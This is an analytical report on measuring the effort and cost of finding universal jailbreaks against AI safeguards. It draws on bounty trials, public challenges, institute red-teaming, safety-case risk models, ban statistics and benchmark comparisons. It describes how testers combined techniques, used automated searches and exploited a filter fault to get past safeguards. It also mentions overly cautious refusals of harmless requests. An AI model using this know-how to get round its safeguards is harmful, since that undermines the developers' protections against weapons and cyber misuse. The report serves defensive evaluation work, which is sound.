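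Leaving out attacks that adapt to the target's replies matters more. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running an adaptive search for every candidate and request would cost too much, but acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The dollar figure is therefore least informative for the models that score best. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert could break such models in weeks.

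The formula also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The price excludes the work of building it, the judge's fees and the attacker's time. The launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the figure as "not a price anyone would pay on a market". It is more useful for comparing models, but it still mixes security with API pricing. If a developer halved its prices and changed nothing else, its model would appear half as secure.

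Timm and colleagues report that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak falls steadily as the required success rate rises from 60 to 90 percent. The task itself can't be getting easier, because any jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests also works on 60 percent. The estimate falls because the confirmation test gets smaller. With the gap fixed at 10 points, the test takes 142 attempts to tell 60 percent from 70, but only 25 to tell 90 percent from 100. This saving outweighs the added cost of having fewer candidates pass. Estimates that use different required rates are therefore not comparable, and the formula can't show how much more a reliable jailbreak costs than an unreliable one.

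The cost also depends on how many attempts the attacker uses to screen each candidate. As that number varies from 0 to 30, the median cost across the five domains ranges from $122 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Three attempts are the cheapest option for both. Grok remained the cheapest model to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting tested.

The labels for those prices are less stable than the ranking. FAR.AI calls a safeguard weak if it costs less than $500 to break, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguard costs $581 to break with screening, which makes it moderate, but $6,200 without screening, which makes it strong even though the test found universal jailbreaks for it.

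### A minimum standard and newer rankings

FAR.AI published the results together with a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. It requires a model to resist known or easily discovered combinations of the 67 techniques, so that none reliably produces usable help with the weapons and cyber threats in the test. A model that fails lacks protections that competitors already use. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and other kinds of harm, so meeting it doesn't show that a model is secure.

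For developers that fall short, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs independently, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. They also recommend testing jailbreak techniques in combination. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that almost none of the techniques work alone, so a developer that tests them one at a time could miss most of the jailbreaks in this study.

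The July results predate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI has promised to add new releases and a section for open-weight models to the leaderboard. Gleave says open-weight models have never taken FAR.AI more than a few hours to break. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already covers both newer models, but it measures the chance that one attempt succeeds, not the cost of finding a jailbreak that works across a whole domain. On requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

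A universal jailbreak can also be expensive to find because the model is overly cautious. Gleave recalls asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being switched to a less capable model after the system treated it as a biology question. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often it answers harmless ones.

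## Hours of expert work and public challenges

FAR.AI's dollar prices leave out the attacker's own time. Other testers measure it by asking people to attack a system and estimating the hours they spend. Some of the fullest records come from Anthropic's trials of *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes the filters' training examples from a list of rules about what to allow and block. In the first version, one filter checked the user's input and another checked the response as Claude produced it and could cut off a harmful answer partway.

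### A two-month bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Anthropic received 800 applications, had Claude 3 Opus score applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

Participants received ten harmful questions and a description of the system's design. They had to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the technique got answered, and paid out $95,000 in total.

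A model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from answers by a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the trial, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, but nine passed seven or more. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five.

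The result of zero depends partly on the threshold Anthropic chose. FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75 percent would have required eight questions, and some of the nine best reports may have reached that. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also show a concerning gap. However, Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were long or generic texts that matched the checklist without giving much practical help. Some answers that passed the half-detail standard therefore probably weren't dangerous.

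One report did seem to succeed on all ten questions, because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the filters, though the distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker. The system also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, so the trial tested a safeguard that was too strict to deploy.

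### Turning logs into hours

Sharma and colleagues estimated working time from usage logs rather than timing the participants. They divided the logs into intervals of fixed length and counted an interval as working time if the participant sent at least one query in it. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey.

The estimate of time worked depends heavily on the length of the interval. If someone sends queries at 9:01, 9:03 and 9:40, this counts as ten minutes of work with five-minute intervals and a full hour with half-hour intervals. Longer intervals capture more of the time people spend thinking between queries, but they also count breaks as work.

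The whole trial took an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the cautious end of this range, "over 3,000 hours." If people exaggerated in the survey, the estimate is too high. Automated queries seem to have had little effect on the estimate, because excluding suspiciously fast traffic changed it by less than 150 hours.

### A week in public

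In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these filters to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be universal and another to be borderline universal.

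The two trials took a similar number of hours and ended differently, but the filters, questions and participants also differed. Participants in the public trial could check each answer with an automatic grader. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is much harder. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

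Prize money may also have helped. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The successes came within days, but by then participants had also had more practice, so we can't tell whether the money or the practice mattered more. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so this participant count probably leaves out everyone who gave up before that.

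### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the old design along with three newer ones. The main change was an *exchange filter*, which checks a response together with the conversation that led to it. In the final system, a check on Claude's internal signals that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter. This system flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it practical to deploy, unlike the 2025 prototype.

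Participants again had eight questions, and the largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. This time Anthropic also counted partial successes. A *high-risk vulnerability* is a technique that produces answers past the half-detail standard for at least six of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Techniques that answered all eight | Time to find |
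|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for the four |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 100 hours, for the one |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 33 hours on average, for the five |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 30 hours, for the one |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are more resistant than the old one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if all the designs were equally strong, a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Both calculations treat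 attempts as independent, which they weren't, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final system, including the time of everyone who found nothing. The person who found its one vulnerability took 30 hours. Either figure could appear in a press release as the time it took to break the system.

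Cunningham and colleagues also point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the fastest of thirteen searches will usually be shorter than a single search, even if the systems are equally strong. The researchers prefer the rate per attempt, because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

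The zeros in the table apply only to the bounty program. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert search times at the UK institute

UK AISI reports how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests involving requests for help with biological misuse, one expert took ten minutes and the other more than seven hours. The first applied a technique that was already public, while the second had to invent a new one, so the roughly fortyfold gap compares two different tasks.

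The UK Government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". UK AISI mentions only two leading systems and doesn't say that the same company made both. It adds that some recent systems still fail against basic, widely available jailbreaks.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), called time to attack "a pretty rough metric" in a talk in December 2025. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave two more comparisons, which appear in this table with the institute's other results:

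| Test | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a public technique |
| System released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours, with a new technique |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two companies | about 30 minutes and 5 hours |
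| GPT-5.5 (2026), cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026), cyberattacks | hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour result applies to an earlier version. UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

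For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document for the model. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol later resisted FAR.AI's fixed attacks in the test reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. OpenAI's fixes may have helped, but the institute's experts had also been able to adapt their attacks to what they saw.

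Each time in the table appears to come from one search, and a single search time is very uncertain. Suppose search times vary like the waiting times for random events (an exponential distribution). If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + r).

If two systems were equally resistant, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 42-fold one between ten minutes and seven hours about 5 percent of the time. For the tenfold gap between the two companies' models, the figure is 18 percent. The true percentages may be lower, because experts start with the same known techniques and their search times probably vary less than this calculation assumes. But the institute had studied more than 30 systems by then, and the largest gap among many systems will look impressive even if chance produced part of it.

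OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses a different measure to describe the improvement in GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, but an expert wouldn't necessarily need five times as long to bypass the model's safeguards. An expert who meets a refusal tries something else, so the time depends on how quickly they find an approach that the tests didn't include.

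### What goes into an hour

Ten minutes of work by someone who already knows a suitable jailbreak relies on the time other people spent finding it. The seven-hour search also relied on earlier work, because UK AISI's team had been attacking leading models for two years and knew what tended to work. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. In the total for Anthropic's bounty trial, an hour counts the same whether it came from a full-time bug hunter or a beginner.

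Automated tools let a person make more attempts in an hour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using its own program to send thousands of prompts to one model until it complied. Anthropic's final trial had 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, about one every half minute. Either scripts sent many of them, or the estimate of hours, which used five-minute intervals, missed much of the time people spent thinking.

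Developers also count machine time. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This would take a single chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in about three days. GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours, and a larger number of hours doesn't mean a more thorough search.

Feedback can shorten a search by showing people which ideas are worth pursuing. Participants in Anthropic's public trial could grade every answer, while those in the earlier trial had to submit a report first. For the later systems, Anthropic also gave participants old questions with their grading checklists, and found that this improved the reports. Someone attacking a real service gets none of this help and may lose an account, so in this respect the trials probably underestimate the hours a real attacker would need.

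Motivation is harder to judge. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first trial, or about $20 per estimated hour, and most participants must have earned much less because the money went mainly to those with successful reports. Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it passed the half-detail standard. A criminal group or a government might value a working jailbreak far more than a bounty hunter does.

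The terms of a bounty affect who takes part, as OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 illustrates. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that the top prize was $25,000 and that the winning prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Testing ran for three months and covered only the Codex desktop app. Someone who expected to need 100 hours and to have a one-in-ten chance of winning would earn an average of $25 an hour. Many capable people would have better offers, so an unclaimed prize could mean that the safeguard is strong or that few experts tried. Readers can tell which only if the developer publishes the number of participants and their hours along with the prize.

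### Why shared hours don't add up

Suppose 100 people each attack a system for 30 hours. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, no matter who does it or what they did before, this is equivalent to one person working for 3,000 hours. But people learn as they work, so someone in their hundredth hour has a better idea of how the filters behave than someone in their first.

A simple way to include learning is to let the hourly chance of success grow in proportion to the time a person has already worked. After t hours it is a × t, where a is a small constant. If person i works for tᵢ hours, the chance that at least one person succeeds is

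1 − e^(−aS/2), where S = t₁² + t₂² + … + t_n².

For 100 people who work 30 hours each, S is 100 × 30², or 90,000. One person reaches the same S after 300 hours, so in this model the group's 3,000 total hours are equivalent to 300 hours of one person's work. If the group has a 10 percent chance of success, one person who worked all 3,000 hours would be almost certain to succeed.

For Anthropic's first trial, the same calculation gives about 350 hours of one person's work, or roughly nine weeks full-time, if the 4,720 hours are divided equally among the 183 participants. The participants certainly didn't all work equally long, and unequal shares raise the figure. If ten of the 100 people in the example worked 200 hours each and the other 90 split the remaining 1,000, the total would equal about 640 hours of one person's work instead of 300. Testers should therefore publish how the hours were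 distributed, or at least how long the most persistent participants worked.

This model leaves out another advantage of a large group. If only one person in 50 would ever think of the right approach, a group of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including such a person. A single expert chosen at random has a 2 percent chance of being one, and extra hours don't raise it. A crowd is therefore better at finding weaknesses that need an unusual idea, but it can't replace a persistent expert for those that need long study.

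The recorded discovery times suggest that some jailbreaks take long study to find. The universal jailbreak for the exchange filter took 100 hours, and a participant in a one-week public challenge would have to work more than 14 hours a day to reach that total. Participants in Anthropic's one-week public challenge averaged 11 hours each, so even thousands more people spending that long might not have found a weakness of this kind.

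### What a long search supports

If skilled people search for many hours before they find a universal jailbreak, the well-known techniques probably don't work, since experts try those first. The safeguard will then stop most people who copy a jailbreak from the internet, at least for now. A long search also gives the provider more chances to notice the attacker, if it monitors its traffic and acts on what it sees. To cite these hours in a safety case, a developer would still have to show how many attackers could make the same effort.

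The hours apply only to the kind of request tested. Davies's team tested one model on both biological misuse and other harmful requests, and the biology figure alone would have been very misleading about the rest. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, because attackers can change the model itself and remove its guardrails.

New tools can also make an old figure useless, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that automated search had bypassed classifiers that had withstood human testers.

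Hours of expert work measure only how long it takes to find a jailbreak for the first time. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, the safeguard's strength depends mainly on how quickly the developer learns of it and blocks it.

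## From test effort to risk in deployed systems

A safeguard that takes an expert thirty hours to break may stop someone who would give up after a weekend but not someone prepared to spend a year. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. An effort figure does not measure severity, and it helps estimate likelihood only when combined with other facts, such as how many people try, how long they keep going and what they could do without the model.

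*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could combine these facts. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The attackers in the example are novices in the field who have less than $30,000 and each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The paper calls each such effort an "attempt", but this section uses "project" to avoid confusion with a single input.

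### From hours to a curve

Experts on the threat first write the requests that such a project would involve. Testers then try to get answers from the protected system, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got through in a given time. The developer combines the curves and extends them past the end of the test to get E(r), the time it takes to get r requests through.

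A single figure, such as the 30 hours behind the one vulnerability in Anthropic's last trial, is only one point on this curve. Suppose one safeguard takes 40 days to break, after which every request gets through immediately, while another takes four days of work per request. Getting ten requests through takes 40 days with either safeguard, but a hundred would take 40 days with the first and 400 with the second.

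The curve is a cautious estimate only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers with a record of breaking safeguards, large rewards for success and no shares in the developer. Testers should also be free to use jailbreaks they find online or buy on black markets, since an attacker could do the same.

### The cost of safeguards to an attacker

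The next step is to compare the protected system with an unprotected one. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a project of t days succeeds with help from the unprotected model, and let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with that model. With safeguards, the same r requests take E(r) days longer, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The safeguards don't change what the attacker can eventually achieve, only how long it takes. Many projects then end before they get that far. If there are a projects a year, each success does damage D, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to continue, the yearly risk is

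R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The *uplift* is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model at all. (The formula printed for the second of these uses p_pre, but the definitions show that it should use the chance of success without any assistant.)

In this invented example, 100 projects start each year. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.1 points with the unprotected model, which the attacker asks one question a day. The last two columns use the two safeguards just described:

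| Length of project | Projects a year | No assistant | Unprotected model | Four days per request | 40 days, then free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 60 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 days | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 200 days | 10 | 2% | 20% | 4% | 16% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

With the first safeguard, each request takes five days in all, so a 50-day project gets as far as a 10-day project would with the unprotected model. With the second, a 50-day project gets equally far, but a 200-day project gets as far as a 160-day project would with the unprotected model. If each success does $10 million of damage, the uplift is $8 million a year with the first safeguard and $32 million with the second, compared with $72 million for the unprotected model. The two safeguards would have received the same rating in a test that stopped after ten requests.

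### When a universal jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. In each run, projects start on random days, and from a chosen day on, the protected model behaves like the unprotected one.

Suppose the safeguard is the one that takes four days per request, and the jailbreak becomes public on day 200. One project began on day 100 and will last 200 days. By day 200 its chance of success is 2 percent, which the unprotected model would have given it in 20 days. The remaining 100 days go at full speed, so the project ends where 120 days with the unprotected model would have taken it, at 12 percent. Without the jailbreak, it would have ended at 4 percent. (The published pseudo-code adds the first 2 percent twice and would give 14.)

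The simulation counts a success when a project ends, so the risk rises gradually. Averaged over many runs, the example gives these yearly rates:

| Days since the jailbreak became public | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

A developer whose limit is four successes a year has 30 days to fix the safeguard or restrict access. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so they consider a one-month response fast enough. They describe the month as arbitrary and the model as a toy with very uncertain inputs. The argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because the developer would have no time to react.

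Two of the assumptions seem optimistic. The simulation keeps the number of projects constant, although a public jailbreak might well attract more people. It also assumes that attackers gain nothing from asking more than their usual number of questions a day, but someone who collected a hundred answers on the first day could keep using them after the fix. Clymer and colleagues suggest setting the daily number at an upper bound, which helps only if the experts can guess that bound.

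### How bans limit the number of attempts

Automated tests usually let the attacker continue after any number of refusals, but a provider can ban an account that keeps triggering its filters. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of getting the account banned. The chance that success comes first is

p / (p + b) = 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 percent,

where p is the chance of success and b the chance of a ban. An account lasts about nine attempts on average, so the 63 percent chance of success within 100 attempts doesn't apply to someone with one account.

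With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises back to 61 percent. On average, the attacker loses b/p accounts before the first success, or ten in this example. Bans therefore add 30 hours to the attack if replacing an account takes three hours, but less than two hours if it takes ten minutes. The benefit of banning depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account. It also grows as the filters improve, since halving p doubles the number of accounts an attacker loses.

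Clymer and colleagues measure the two parts separately so that testers work on jailbreaks instead of opening accounts. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

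Attackers can avoid some bans by searching for jailbreaks on an open-weight model on their own computer, where they have no account to lose. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that some of the resulting inputs also work on other models.

Attackers can also get the answer from another model. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models could produce the one working exploit in the bypass report. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and blocking it in one model prevented little harm. When a developer calculates uplift, the fair baseline is therefore a world with every other available model, which is usually more dangerous than one with no AI assistant.

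Anthropic builds this moving baseline into its draft severity scale. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### One discovery, many users

The effort of finding a jailbreak overstates the effort per user when the jailbreak is shared. The universal jailbreak that took a participant 100 hours in Anthropic's bounty program would have averaged six minutes of work per person if 1,000 people had shared it. FAR.AI's dollar figures have the same limitation, since Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, and later users pay only for their own requests.

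People shared jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded universal jailbreaks, voted on whether they worked and saw the most popular ones at the top of the page. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, used records from the site. A newcomer to the site could therefore use a jailbreak without having to search for one or do most of the testing.

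Anthropic's draft scale gives a public technique the full score for discoverability, and gives zero to one that took months of specialist work and is kept secret by a trusted reporter. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar measure called diffusion, which ranges from a jailbreak limited to a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy. On either scale, a jailbreak can become much more severe overnight if someone publishes it, even if the model hasn't changed.

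The invented example shows what a delay in fixing a public jailbreak costs. About 22 projects are active on any given day, and each gains an extra 0.08 percentage points from a day with the jailbreak. A jailbreak that stays open for L days therefore adds about

22 × 0.0008 × L ≈ 0.018 × L

successes, some of which come after the fix. Thirty days add about half a success and one day adds about a fiftieth. If public jailbreaks don't overlap, the yearly total depends on their number multiplied by the days each stays open. Two that last 30 days do as much harm as four that last 15. Under these assumptions, a developer that halves its response time gains as much as one that makes public jailbreaks half as frequent.

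### How long fixes take

The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains both its model and its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several testers edited copies of one that works, so that the measured effect of patching depends less on chance. Much less is recorded about real systems. The best-documented recent case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials about its bypass on the night of Thursday, June 11. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 and restored it on July 1 with a new filter.

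The 19 days between those dates are not a typical patch time, because nobody could use the model in the meantime and its return depended on the government as well as on the filter. CNAS writes that the export order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, while Anthropic describes a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work. The two accounts differ on how urgent the fix was, so they don't establish whether the response was slow.

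Anthropic says that the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The figure covers only that technique, and a modified version might succeed more often. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic has since promised to begin work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. These commitments cover when work starts, but outsiders lack a record covering many jailbreaks that shows when each was first used, when the developer learned of it and when a fix stopped it. The date of first use may be impossible to establish if attackers keep their discoveries secret.

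### What ban figures and chat logs show

Providers' enforcement reports include large figures, but few can be used to answer these questions. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Its next update (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and its January update (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. In that period, 52,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans.

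These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, with no breakdown by reason, so they don't show how many people Anthropic banned for jailbreaking. They also omit the figures needed to calculate the k a real attacker has: how many attempts those people made before they were banned, how many succeeded and how many came back with new accounts. Fewer than 4 percent of banned users appealed, so the low number of reversals doesn't give an error rate.

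A more detailed report, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In the longer version, Anthropic explains that it chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify their techniques. The accounts show what some attackers did, but they can't be used to estimate how common such attackers are, because they were selected for detail and exclude attackers Anthropic never noticed.

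Researchers outside the companies can study public collections of conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers more than two million of them and measures the complexity of jailbreaks using vocabulary, compressibility, human ratings and other metrics. These metrics describe the finished text, so they can't show how long someone worked on a jailbreak before using it. A copied prompt may be complex even though the person who pasted it did no work.

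### Estimating jailbreaks across all users

Without counts from real traffic, one can still calculate what a given share of attackers would produce. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use the approximation

chance of a jailbreak per turn ≈ η × attack success rate per turn,

where η is the share of users who are attackers and everyone else contributes almost nothing. In their tests, the attack succeeded on 5 to 25 percent of turns. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, the rate across all users is 5 to 25 jailbreaks per 100,000 turns. A service with ten million turns a day would then have 500 to 2,500 jailbreaks a day.

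Estimating such a low probability P to within about 10 percent by direct sampling takes roughly 100/P samples, or two million when P is 5 in 100,000. Wang and colleagues instead use *subset simulation*, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. They score each response by how close a filter model's internal signals for it are to those for known jailbreaks, keep roughly the top tenth, generate more responses like those, and repeat. If each step keeps one response in ten, four steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

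A high score isn't proof of a jailbreak, so the method includes a correction:

rate of jailbreaks = rate of high scores × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that score high. If 2 responses in 10,000 score high, with 75 percent precision and 60 percent recall, the jailbreak rate is 2.5 in 10,000.

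On a small Llama model, the best version came within 2.6 percent of the reference rates on average, but those rates were uncertain by about 28 percent either way, so the result shows agreement with a rough measurement. For a different kind of attack, recalculating the correction from new labelled examples reduced the error from about 42 percent to 2.9 percent. A provider would have to repeat this recalculation as attacks changed.

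The larger uncertainty is η, which Wang and colleagues chose rather than measured. If the true share of attackers is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too high, however accurate the simulation. They also acknowledge that multiplying by η does not model how real users behave. Providers can best estimate η because they can sample their own traffic, but outsiders can't estimate it from the published ban totals.

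### Weighting severity by likelihood

A count of jailbreaks also treats every harmful answer alike, although many will never lead to any harm. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the answer.

The researchers use the difficulty of an act as an indirect measure of how likely it is, assuming that harder acts are less likely. A language model rates how hard each request would be to carry out, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), taking into account expertise, equipment, time and legality. People checked a sample of the ratings.

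They then rated the harmful prompts in two large public collections of real conversations, which averaged 1.35 and 1.13 in difficulty. Four common test sets averaged about 1.5 times as high. The harmful requests in these logs are therefore mostly for things that are easy to do. The logs may miss the most dangerous users, who have good reason to avoid a public research chatbot, and the filters that picked out harmful prompts would miss a well-disguised one.

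Models were less likely to resist requests for acts that were easy to carry out. For one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, medium-severity requests succeeded 34 percent of the time when the act was easiest and never when it was hardest. An average success rate over a test set full of hard acts would make such a model look safer than it is for the requests it mostly receives.

This doesn't mean developers should move their effort from rare catastrophes to common crimes, because multiplying scores on five-point scales can hide large differences in expected harm. An act with severity 5 and likelihood 1 gets the same score as one with severity 1 and likelihood 5. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people is ten expected deaths, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one person is 0.01. Anthropic's draft scale partly addresses this by making each severity level several times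 worse than the one below. To calculate expected harm, Chen and colleagues would also need to know how often people act on the answers they get, which chat logs don't record.

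## When figures for two systems can be compared

Developers use attack success rates to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers use them to argue that a new attack is stronger than earlier ones. Chouldechova and colleagues say such claims require both figures to estimate the same kind of quantity (*conceptual coherence*) and to measure it accurately (*measurement validity*). In their analogy, if one drug trial reports two-year survival on a new drug and another reports three-year survival on the old one, the difference doesn't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

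### Different quantities with the same name

Their main case is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2 13B by changing the settings that control how it picks words. The paper reports a success rate of 89 percent for this method and 31 percent for a gradient attack. The 89 percent comes from 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, which then went to the judge. The gradient attack searched for 500 steps but produced only one response per request. In effect, the paper compared an ASR@392 with an ASR@1. The number of attempts alone could explain the gap, because even a request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt almost always gets through within 392 attempts.

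Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging responses to 392 of the 500 inputs that the gradient search produces. Both attacks would then have the same number of responses judged, but they would still use different amounts of computation. If each step takes as much computation as 92 responses, as in Beyer and colleagues' comparison, 500 steps take as much as 46,000 responses, over a hundred times what the other attack uses. The published figures therefore can't show which attack works better per attempt, though they may well show which one uses less computation.

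Figures for current products also differ in kind. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Anthropic also counts the share of test environments in which at least one attempt worked, which is a stricter standard. OpenAI's single score for GPT-5.5 measures robustness, so higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100 percent gives a failure rate, but the two companies' tests would still differ in the attacks used and the part of the product tested.

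Systems can also differ in whether the attacker tuned the attack on them before the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* chose the attack settings that worked best against three models. One of these, Qwen2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems in the final test, and it had helped write the inputs for one attack. The paper warns that the benchmark may exaggerate this model's weakness.

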